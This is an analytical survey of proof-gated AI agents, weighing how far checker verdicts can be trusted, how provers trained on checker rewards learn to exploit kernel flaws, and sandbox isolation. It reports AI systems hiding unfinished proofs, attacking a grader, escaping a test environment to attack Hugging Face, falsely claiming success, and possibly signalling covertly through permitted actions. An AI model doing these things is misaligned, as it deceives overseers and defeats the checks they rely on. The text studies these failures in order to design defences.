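Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, assumes that AI agents may cheat. He focuses on security analysis, where a solver often has to report that no attack exists. Anybody can inspect an attack that the solver finds, but a report that there is none gives people nothing to inspect. In his system the solver must therefore supply a certificate, and the answer counts only if a verified checker accepts it. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications, which the agents then could not easily change.

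Philipp tested his own system by planting defects in it. By his account, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools around them, which protect the specifications and enforce the process, let attacks through in six places that he then fixed. Those tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. In an earlier test, a checker with two swapped commands passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the proof covered the checker's decision but not the line that printed it. Similarly, an agent's checker could be sound but connected to the pump so that the commands it rejects are the ones carried out.

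### The argument for the design

The case for proof-gated agents depends on four premises:

1. The proposer can affect the world only through actions that the checker has accepted.
2. The checker is sound: if it accepts a proof, the condition really follows from the world model.
3. The world model is accurate enough, and the condition rules out everything that people want to rule out.
4. The default action is acceptable whenever the checker refuses.

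If all four hold, everything the agent does is acceptable. None of them depends on whether the proposer is honest, confused or hostile, so its designers do not have to know. Other approaches to AI safety usually need some such knowledge. Testing, for instance, is informative only if the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. A proof-gated design replaces claims about a huge neural network with claims about a small program and a written condition, which people can study in advance. Both stay the same if a stronger model becomes the proposer.

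A small experiment in Lu (2026), *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows that a better proposer can leave the set of acceptable results unchanged. The task was to repair tiny logic programs, and a harness enforced which parts of a program the search could edit. When every operator could be changed, a search that learned from its failures needed about 10 calls to the checker on average and a blind search needed 1,094, but both could solve the same 2,187 tasks. When only the lowest level of the program could be edited, 81 tasks were solvable, and no search could solve more. Lu's searches were simple procedures, not AI models, but the argument does not depend on how the search works.

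Proof-gating depends on a checker without faults. A more skilled agent finds acceptable actions faster, but it also finds the checker's faults faster, as the searches of Lean's kernel showed in the summer of 2026.

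## What a checker's verdict is worth against a stronger proposer

A checker accepts a proof either because the proof is real, meaning that every step follows the rules of the logic, or because a flaw in the checker lets a bad proof through. Suppose a proposer works on one statement until the checker accepts something or time runs out. Let r be the chance that the run ends with a real proof, and e the chance that it ends with a bad one. A run cannot end both ways, so:

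```
chance that an accepted proof is real  =  r / (r + e)
```

Here are some invented numbers to show how the formula behaves:

| Statement | r | Accepted proof is real if e is 1 in a million | Accepted proof is real if e is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lemma | 9 in 10 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| Hard conjecture | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 9% |
| False statement | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The flaw hardly matters for an ordinary lemma, because the proposer nearly always finds a real proof. For a hard conjecture, the same rise in e can take an accepted proof from almost certainly correct to probably wrong. If the statement is false, every acceptance is an error, because a consistent logic has no real proof of it. A bad proof of a true statement also counts as an error here, so the conjecture itself is more likely to be true than the table suggests.

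A flaw that yields a proof of False can be used to prove any statement, so breaking the checker takes the same effort for a lemma as for the Riemann Hypothesis. A real proof of the Riemann Hypothesis takes far more effort than a real proof of a lemma. Once statements are hard enough, a proposer rewarded only for acceptance does better by attacking the checker.

For an honest author, e is tiny because a mistake has to trigger the flaw by accident. If an author makes 1,000 wrong steps in a project, and one wrong step in a billion triggers the flaw, e is about one in a million. A proposer that looks for flaws can read the kernel's source code and search for an input that triggers the same flaw, and e is then the chance that the search succeeds.

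A stronger proposer also finds more real proofs. If r and e for the hard conjecture both become a thousand times larger, an accepted proof is still real 99 per cent of the time. For a false statement, r stays at zero and only e grows. This is the case whenever a proof-gated agent proposes something unsafe. The formula that would let the agent pump 30 litres into the tank is false, so the checker can accept a proof of it only by mistake.

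### More attempts

Suppose attempts are independent, and each has a chance p of producing a real proof and a chance q of exploiting a flaw. The first accepted proof is real with chance p/(p + q), no matter how many attempts it took. More attempts do harm when a statement has no proof, or none within the proposer's reach, because any accepted proof must then exploit a flaw, and each attempt is another chance to do so.

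Suppose that, of 1,000 statements, 900 are easy (p = 1/2) and 100 are false, and that q = 1/100,000 for all of them.

1. After 10 attempts at each, the proposer has proved about 899 of the easy statements, and very probably none of its accepted proofs is bad.
2. After 100,000 attempts at each, it has proved all the easy ones and has accepted "proofs" of about 63 false ones. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which here is 63 per cent.

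Nearly everything the checker accepted after the first few dozen attempts was wrong. Likewise, if an agent makes 1,000 unsafe proposals a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting a flaw, there is about a 31 per cent chance that at least one gets through within a year.

The audit by Vamshi and Yang of the smaller DeepSeek prover, which had learned to hide unfinished proofs, gives real figures:

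| Search method | Attempts per problem | Proofs that compiled | Real proofs after the audit | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 59% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 57% |

With plain sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts produced one more real proof and four more bad ones. These are small numbers from single runs. The same audit found no bad proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, and none from the DeepSeek model on two sets of physics problems. So e depends on the proposer and the problem as well as the checker.

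Machines can easily make many attempts. According to kirancodes.me, the attack on the verified compression library lasted about 19 hours, and the most substantial bug it found was in Lean's runtime, not in the library. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps round to a small number, so the runtime reserves too little memory.

No number of failed attacks can prove that a checker has no flaws. Kang and Kim point out that one example is enough to show a program has a flaw, but "no flaw" is a claim about every possible input and needs a proof. They show that a better proposer doesn't remove this limit. Any search that tries a limited number of candidates for each program, and concludes there is no flaw when it finds none, is wrong about infinitely many flawed programs, whichever model suggests the candidates. The theorem is about programs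 in general, so people can still prove a particular kernel correct, as Candle's developers did.

### Training on the verdict

So far q has been fixed, but developers often train AI provers on the checker's verdict, and that can raise q. In a common method, the model writes several answers to one problem and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Each answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

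Suppose the model makes four attempts at a hard conjecture. Three are honest failures and one exploits a flaw, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the exploit a weight of +1.73 in the training update and each honest attempt a weight of −0.58. On an easy lemma, the honest attempts would have earned rewards too, and the exploit would have had no advantage. Training therefore reinforces exploits most strongly on hard problems, provided that the model finds one at least once.

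Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how models respond to flawed checkers. They trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that knew the right answers but had deliberate errors added:

- When the checker made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good.
- When it also accepted answers that were nearly right, the models learned to give near misses. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving.
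- When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy collapsed.

The checker's error rate at the start did not predict the outcome. Some runs collapsed even though the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. In another comparison, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides, and so made more mistakes, only stopped progress. These experiments show how quickly a model can come to rely on a flaw once it has found it, but not how often training would uncover a kernel bug, which is far harder to hit than the word "python".

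Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found the same pattern. In one, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of the questions still scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test, against 76 per cent with correct rewards. In another, an AI judge provided the rewards, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Whether a particular run finds a flaw is partly luck, so the chance that at least one run finds it grows with the number of models a developer trains.

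One way to detect this is to add statements known to be false (the case r = 0) to the training problems, as GasStationManager (2025) suggested in *A more robust RL pipeline?*. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a flaw. Developers could also include a statement together with its negation and check whether both are "proved". Rute replied that a model may not try to prove something blatantly false. GasStationManager also worried that discarding every model caught this way might leave only models that avoid the traps.

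Rute proposed using a fast checker during training and stricter checks for published results. The stricter checks would catch a bad proof, but by then the model may have learned to produce mostly bad proofs. Gupta and Joshi report that using a perfect checker on every tenth training step kept models from getting stuck. Preventing a collapse required it on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger.

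### A second checker

If a bad proof has fooled one checker, let s be the chance that it also fools a second. A bad proof then gets past both with chance e × s. Take the hard conjecture again, with r at 1 in 10,000 and e at 1 in 1,000:

| Second checker | s | Chance that a bad proof passes both | Accepted proof is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Fails independently and equally often | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 99% |
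| Shares one flaw in ten | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Has all the same flaws | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

A small overlap removes most of the benefit. Nobody has measured s for proof kernels, though the flaw that nanoda shared with Lean's kernel in August shows it isn't negligible.

Researchers have measured how much errors overlap among AI models that judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. If k judges have errors that correlate at ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), their agreement is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine judges with ρ = 0.391 are therefore worth 2.18 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports ten judges worth 3.51, with ρ = 0.206. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five.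 Kernels follow exact rules and their errors probably overlap less, but counting the checkers that agree could still overstate the evidence.

Using independent checkers also helps less against a proposer that can attack them one at a time. Suppose each checker has a flaw that takes 1,000 attempts on average to find. A proposer that sees both verdicts needs about 2,000 attempts to find both flaws, and can then try to combine them in one proof. If it sees only whether both checkers accepted, it has to hit both flaws at once, which takes about a million attempts. Hiding the second verdict helps only if the proposer has no copy of the second checker, and Lean's kernel and nanoda are both public.

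Philipp uses AI agents to build checkers for solver results. For most certificate formats, separate agents write two checkers that use different data structures and proof tools. He acknowledges that the two are not isolated, because the agents that write the second checker read the specification and proofs behind the first.

A very different kind of check might overlap less. GasStationManager gave two general language models the DeepSeek proof that relied on `apply?`, and both flagged that this step proved nothing. They also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors, because they could not follow its chain of tactics. A reviewer like this lowers e but also rejects some valid proofs.

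### Size as a measure of security

Length affects a kernel's security, but a proof of correctness can matter more. BCF's checker in Linux had 13 known bugs in about 5,000 lines. At that rate, a 500-line kernel would have one or two, and a proposer needs only one to exploit. Keel, the replacement for BCF's checker, has about 6,600 lines of C but is much safer because its developers proved the code correct.

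Line counts also leave out whatever the kernel runs on. Lean's overflowing reference counter was in the runtime, and GMP, which had faults in older versions, is an outside library. A short kernel is easier for attackers to read too, but this helps them only if the kernel has a flaw.

A simple logic is a better sign of a reliable checker than a short program is, because it rules out some kinds of mistake altogether, as in Metamath. But Isabelle, whose logic is simpler than Rocq's, accepted circular definitions for years.

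Years of ordinary use show that e is small for honest users, but they are little evidence that it is small for a hostile proposer, because users rarely write the inputs an attacker would. BCF's checker handled real programs without trouble despite its 13 bugs.

Hostile testing measures the right thing, the chance that an attack succeeds, but only for the tester's own level of skill. If a million independent attacks all fail, the chance of success per attack is probably below 3 in a million, by the statistical rule of three. A stronger model has a different chance of success, as the searches of Lean's kernel between March and August 2026 showed.

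### A bet on expert scrutiny

People can still catch a bad proof that passes every checker. Suppose experts would expose 99 per cent of such proofs within a few days. For the hard conjecture with e at 1 in 1,000, an accepted proof starts with a 9 per cent chance of being real. If no one exposes it in those few days, the chance rises to 91 per cent.

In September 2026 two formal-methods practitioners bet $256 on how well this works. One of them predicts that within a year:

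- somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result, and it will pass Comparator;
- at least two experienced Lean programmers will examine and discuss it;
- the proof will turn out to be flawed, because of either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean, and finding the flaw will take at least 48 hours.

The loser will donate to a charity the winner chooses. Both bettors expect AI models to keep finding bugs in Lean and using them to cheat, and both think such a proof would be a sign of serious misalignment.

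The one who expects it to happen works in security and formal methods. He argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, where a program can check every answer, and that such training keeps producing models that cheat. He thinks some of the bugs that OpenAI reported to Lean's developers may have been found this way, and says it is unclear whether people found them all deliberately. The Lean Language Reference attributes them to "AI adversarial testing", which suggests a deliberate search but leaves open how each one first appeared. He also cites Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting the physics of its chips, to show that security depends on assumptions nobody thought to question.

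His opponent writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. He thinks experts have so many ways to inspect a suspicious Lean proof that no trick would survive them all. For example, the bad definition behind the false Collatz proof fails if someone prints it as source code and feeds it back to Lean. A program could do this for every definition in a project. Tampering with how Lean processes a file also takes distinctive commands, which a text search can often find. Experts can also examine an exported proof without running any of its author's code. He worries most about volume, because an AI model can hide a small trick in a hundred million lines. He admits he has thought less about wrong statements.

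The terms favour the second bettor in one respect, because he loses only if somebody discovers the flaw. He could win even if a bad proof had been accepted, so his winning would be weak evidence that every proof accepted that year was good.

### Whether repairs keep up

Finding flaws can make a checker safer, because a kernel is a finite program and developers repair the flaws people report. Suppose a kernel has ten flaws, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found and exploited in a run, so e is about 1 in 1,000. Repairing nine reduces e to 1 in 10,000, and an accepted proof of the hard conjecture goes from 9 to 50 per cent likely to be real. A good repair can also block faults that nobody has found yet. For example, Lean 4.34.0 made the kernel enforce a restriction on how a new data type may appear in its own definition. Previously, only the front end enforced it.

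In their discussion, GasStationManager expected a "constant arms race", while Rute questioned whether there will always be more bugs. He thought that a small, heavily inspected core, backed by further checkers and a formal proof of the kernel, could leave very little to attack.

Rute's view is stronger for a kernel whose logic stays fixed, because repairs then add up. In the example, though, a new model that is ten times better at finding the last flaw brings e back to 1 in 1,000, so repairs have to outpace improvements in the models. Repairs also depend on somebody reporting the flaws. Security researchers usually report the ones they find, but a model in training is rewarded for exploiting them and doesn't report them. GasStationManager complained that in current training, when models break the checker, "we would not be notified".

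## Where the comparison between proof kernels and agent checkers fails

Suppose developers removed the last flaw from a checker. The agent behind it could still do harm, because a small kernel needs more than correct code to be useful. It works in mathematics partly because of seven facts about mathematics:

1. The statement is short and exact.
2. The proof concerns the thing itself, not a model of it.
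3. A proof is inert data, which can't interfere with the machine that checks it.
4. People can withdraw a wrong verdict.
5. Any valid proof of a statement is as good as any other.
6. Rejecting a proof does no harm.
7. The checker and its rules stay the same while the proposer works.

### Exact statements

Mathlib states the Riemann Hypothesis in a few lines. People sometimes get such statements wrong, but they can correct them and agree on them. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this action is safe". According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical form. What counts as safe also varies with the users and the setting.

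Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, try to avoid relying on such a formula. In their design, an agent can use a tool only after a trusted program called the Airlock has accepted a proof that the call complies with a contract. In their running example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family under a contract that limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the passport to be sent only to a designated consulate, and permits only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

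These clauses are exact, but together they can still omit something the user needs. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. Every call would pass the check, and the family would get a trip it can't use. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that AI systems could draft the clauses and search for such absurd but permitted outcomes before anyone signs. That should catch many gaps, but not all. Metz, who reported for the New York Times on companies that want to verify ordinary software with Lean, similarly notes that somebody has to write a program's specification first, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use the program.

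The hotel clause depends on a judgement that no formula captures, so the parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and treat the rating the model records as the truth. "The recorded rating is at least 7" is an exact statement. But a hotel can write its description to get a higher rating than it deserves, so the protection is only as good as the model's judgement, however carefully the Airlock checks the proof.

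The better approach is to prove a narrower property than safety, such as that a trip will cost at most 2,000 euros. That limit doesn't cover most of what could go wrong on the trip, but it gives a family worried about overspending the protection it wants. Designers can add clauses for other harms as they think of them.

### Proofs about a model

A proof about a pump or a payment is about a description of it, which may be wrong, whereas a theorem about the zeta function is about the function itself.

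Kang and Kim separate the provability of a safety claim from its truth. A proof of safety applies to the real system only if the checker is sound, the theory is consistent, the formal definition of safety matches what people mean by it, and the model matches the system in use. Mathematical proofs also need a sound checker, a consistent theory and definitions that match what people mean, but they don't need the last condition because they make no claims about a deployed system.

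Their example is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. One component, a registry from which the agents could download software packages, had limited access to the internet. The agents got out through it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment but had no proof that it was secure. Suppose it had written one, using a model in which agents can only compute and request packages, and the registry fetches packages from one approved source. The proof that no agent can reach any other machine might go like this:

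1. At the start, no agent has reached another machine.
2. Computing inside the environment contacts nobody.
3. Requesting a package makes the registry contact the approved source and nothing else.
4. So no sequence of steps, however long, reaches another machine.

Any sound kernel should accept this argument, because line 3 follows from the model. But the real registry could also be made to send other requests on an agent's behalf, which the model omitted. Kang and Kim conclude that such a proof would have been valid and the agents would have escaped anyway. Rechecking the proof with independent kernels would not have prevented the escape.

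A model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, however. It is enough that it allows for everything that can really happen. Ciliberto and colleagues use this to protect the family's budget. The Airlock records each booking at the most the hotel may charge, and the argument then has three steps:

1. The hotels charge no more than the recorded amounts (a fact about the payment service).
2. The recorded amounts add up to at most 2,000 euros (the checker enforces this).
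3. So the hotels charge at most 2,000 euros.

If the records add up to 1,950 euros and a hotel adds a tourist tax of 80 that the payment service fails to block, the family pays 2,030, even though every proof is valid. A model in which hotels can charge any amount would avoid this mistake, but then no booking would pass. Allowing for more possibilities in the model makes the system safer but also makes it refuse more bookings.

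Engineers have long worked with imperfect models. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes how formal guarantees for robots and vehicles fail when the real setting differs from the test setting.

A capable agent adds a further difficulty because it may search for whatever the formal model left out, whereas a bridge doesn't search for the load its designers forgot.

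A proof about a changing world can also go out of date, which a theorem never does. If the gauge on the 100-litre tank reads 70 litres, with an error of up to 2 litres, the agent can prove that 28 more litres will fit. But if rain adds up to a litre a minute and the agent needs ten minutes to find its proof, the tank may hold 82 litres by then, so the agent can prove only that 18 litres will fit. Ciliberto and colleagues require each proof to cover a set number of later steps, and the Airlock discards a proof that arrives too late.

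### Inert input

An exported Lean proof contains only declarations, so a bad one does nothing except fail the check. An agent is a running program that may find a way to reach the checker's machine. It could then change the condition being checked, substitute a different action after the check, or act without going through the checker. According to Kang and Kim, the agents in the July incident first attacked the grader, the program that scored them.

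An agent can invalidate a checker's verdicts without tampering with the checker. Suppose the agent has its own access to a mailbox and deletes messages while an approved tool is reading them. The proof assumed that nobody would do this. The designers could widen the model to cover everything an agent might do, but if that includes breaking the contract, no call could pass the check.

Ciliberto and colleagues isolate the agent instead. It runs in a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. If the contract allows it, the agent can connect to the company that runs its AI model, but it has no other network access. They prove that, under these conditions, anything that happens during a tool call could also have happened with no agent present. The designers then need to study only the tools and the outside services, and can replace the agent without repeating that study.

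This restores most of what an exported proof offers, but only if the agent is actually isolated. Kang and Kim point out that a sandbox blocks only what passes through it, so its designers need a complete list of the ways out. OpenAI's list included the registry but described it incorrectly. The connection to the AI company is another way out, because the company receives whatever the agent sees, even when every tool call carries a proof.

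### Verdicts that people can withdraw

Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture stood for three days. Developers then repaired the kernel, and anyone who had believed the result could stop believing it. But when an agent's checker wrongly accepts a proof, the agent acts at once. If it sends the family's passport to a stranger, rechecking the proof may reveal the flaw but won't get the passport back.

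Designers can make many actions reversible. In the travel contract, the Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee until the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, and otherwise refunds it. A bank can hold a transfer for a few days, and a software company can keep the previous version of its program.

How much reversibility helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the error. The two practitioners who bet on a flawed Lean proof set 48 hours as the minimum time experts would need to expose it. By then, a payment held for a week could still be stopped, but a valve that had to open within a second would already have opened. Somebody also has to establish that an action is reversible in the real world, since a deleted file, for example, is recoverable only if the backup works.

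### Interchangeable proofs

Lean's kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Mathematicians may prefer a short proof to a million lines of machine output, but the theorem has the same consequences either way.

Two actions that satisfy the same condition can have very different effects. With the gauge at 70, the pump's checker accepts any amount up to 28 litres. Suppose the water comes from a well that a village also uses. The condition doesn't cover the well, so an agent that always pumps 28 litres passes, as does one that pumps only what people need. An agent could also use the amounts to send a message. Each choice among the 29 whole numbers from 0 to 28 conveys almost five bits, so 21 pumpings could pass a hundred bits to anyone reading the water meter.

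In the travel example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the agreed AI model hasn't rated the hotel yet. The agent then requests a rating, which is 5, too low for the booking to pass. If the rating were 7, the booking would pass, even with a better hotel next door at the same price. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that an agent that optimises within the clauses will push at the points where the clauses differ from the parties' intentions. A more capable agent will find more of these points, and it can exploit them even if the checker has no flaws.

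Tighter conditions help. The contract could require the best-rated hotel within the budget, and the pump's condition could require the smallest amount that brings the level to 90. But if a condition completely determines the action, a simple program can often do the job without a capable agent. The exception is a task whose answer is easy to specify but hard to find, which is common in mathematics.

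### Harmless refusals

When a kernel rejects a proof, the conjecture stays open. Kang and Kim note that a failed search in mathematics wastes only the budget spent on it. Philipp can take the same view of his checkers for security analysis, because a wrong refusal "costs coverage, never soundness".

An agent's checker will refuse some safe actions because the agent runs out of time, the model is too coarse, or no proof exists. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal system can certify every acceptable behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. This limit doesn't matter for the pump, where simple arithmetic settles every case, but it could matter for conditions that no calculation is guaranteed to settle.

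For cases where doing nothing is dangerous, Ciliberto and colleagues add a trusted routine that the Airlock runs by itself, whatever the agent is doing. Suppose that the tank loses 2 litres a minute and must never hold less than 20, and that the routine checks the gauge every five minutes:

1. If the gauge reads g, the tank holds at least g − 2 litres.
2. It loses at most 10 litres before the next check.
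3. Waiting is therefore safe if g − 12 ≥ 20, which means that g is at least 32.
4. If the gauge reads less than 32, the routine pumps 20 litres. The tank held less than 34, so it can't overflow.

People can prove this routine safe once, before the agent starts, and the checker can then refuse the agent's requests without letting the tank run dry.

The approach needs a simple action that is safe in every situation that can arise. A car sliding on ice may have none. The routine that Ciliberto and colleagues describe ends the contract by default when waiting is no longer safe. That works for a travel booking, where the family gets a refund, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

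### A fixed checker

Lean's developers do change its kernel, but they do it in public, and the proofs it checks cannot change it. A proposer that could edit the kernel could get its claims accepted without proving them.

An agent that writes software may have good reasons to improve its own checker, for instance to make it faster. Philipp's AI agents write checkers, but people review the specifications, and the system then blocks the agents from changing those specifications. This prevents tampering but doesn't fix a bad specification.

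Lu proposes testing a replacement by checking whether the new system accepts anything the old one would have rejected, regardless of how their code differs. The comparison has to cover the whole system. Suppose that an outer program passes only commands of type A to the checker. Letting the checker accept type B as well would change nothing, because no type B command reaches it. But if the checker already accepts type B and somebody loosens the outer program, dangerous commands get through even though the checker's code hasn't changed.

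Cai and colleagues proved that Keel's fast C code accepts only what its Lean version accepts. Such a proof avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, because it doesn't require the theory to prove itself sound. People who trusted the old checker can trust the new one for the same reasons. With such a proof, an agent could speed up its checker many times over without weakening it. If the new checker is more permissive, people have to decide whether the extra actions are acceptable, because the old rules don't cover them. Lu adds that a successor's better benchmark score doesn't show that it will do better in use, which takes separate evidence.

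### Which gaps engineering can close

Engineers can do something about each of the seven differences, but every measure relies on a fact about the world that no kernel can check.

| Fact about mathematics | Substitute for an agent | What people must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statements | Narrow clauses | The clauses cover the harms that matter |
| Proofs about the thing itself | Models that allow for more than can happen | Nothing happens outside the model |
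| Inert input | Exported proofs and isolation | The list of ways out is complete |
| Verdicts that people can withdraw | Delays, escrow and backups | Somebody notices in time, and undoing works |
| Interchangeable proofs | Conditions that fix more of the result | The remaining differences don't matter |
| Harmless refusals | A trusted routine | It has a safe action in every situation |
| A fixed checker | Replacements proved no more permissive | The agent can't alter the checker some other way |

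Designers can most easily restore isolation and control over the checker, since both concern a machine they build themselves. Whether actions can be reversed and whether a safe fallback exists depend on the task. Engineering can't supply a formula for safety in general, a proof that a model has left nothing out, or a guarantee that all permitted actions are equally good in open-ended work.

The substitutes are still worth having, because their remaining assumptions are easier to examine than a neural network's intentions. An engineer can list one computer's connections and test each of them. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties record who answers for each assumption, such as the payment service for its limits on charges, and perhaps back this with deposits or insurance. They note that compensation deals with the consequences of a failure but doesn't prevent it.

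### Narrow domains

The best defence of the analogy is that much useful work resembles mathematics closely enough for most of the seven facts to hold. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help prove the correctness of xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and took 102 days, including building its framework. According to one of the theorems, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

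The theorem is exact, and the proof is a file that does nothing by itself. A rejected proof took up the researchers' time but harmed nobody. Any accepted proof was as good as another, because the AI's choice of proof didn't change the operating system's code. If somebody finds a bug in Rocq, people can recheck the file. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

The model is the weak point here too. The proof describes the processor with the official formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and the researchers found a bug in that model as well. They had to write their own model of memory and devices. The theorem covers only what the system may print, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds.

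Cryptographic code suits the approach because its specifications are mathematical. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote proofs for two libraries in real use. People had fixed the specifications, and the AI could not change the code that runs, so accepted results could differ only in the proofs. In some runs the AI falsely claimed success, and the developers concluded that a rule works only if a program enforces it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and had AI provers complete the proofs. Lean's kernel checks every proof, but people still have to trust the translation.

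The analogy weakens once the AI writes the program as well as the proof. For example, AI agents built the compression library that Claude attacked for a night. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of the library's main theorems, which says that compressing data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Taken alone, the theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, so it leaves whoever writes the program a lot of freedom. The attack found no memory errors in the library's own code, but a 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes could crash the program. No theorems covered the part that reads the declared size.

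The forum post *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* proposes extending the narrow approach to very powerful AI by keeping an untrusted AI in isolation and asking it only mathematically specified problems. The AI would have to convince a checker through an interactive proof, in which the checker asks a series of questions that are very likely to expose a false claim. In principle this works for any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Such an AI could do little harm if its only output were a yes or no to a question that people had fixed in advance, but it would also be of limited use, because most practical problems aren't stated as theorems. If people asked it for a design and then built that design, the effects that nobody specified would matter again.

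Narrow proofs could still make broader agents safer, because isolating a program is a narrow problem. The xv6 theorem covers a sandbox in which a user can run any unverified program, including an agent. Whatever that program does, it can't corrupt the operating system, and it can change files only through access it was given at the start.

Preventing information leaks is harder. Kaashoek and Zeldovich haven't proved that one program can't observe another's data. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel built for high security, cover leaks through the kernel's stored data but not timing channels, where one program signals to another by varying how long something takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* says that researchers have tested mechanisms to block timing channels in seL4 and are working on a formal account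 of them that they can verify.
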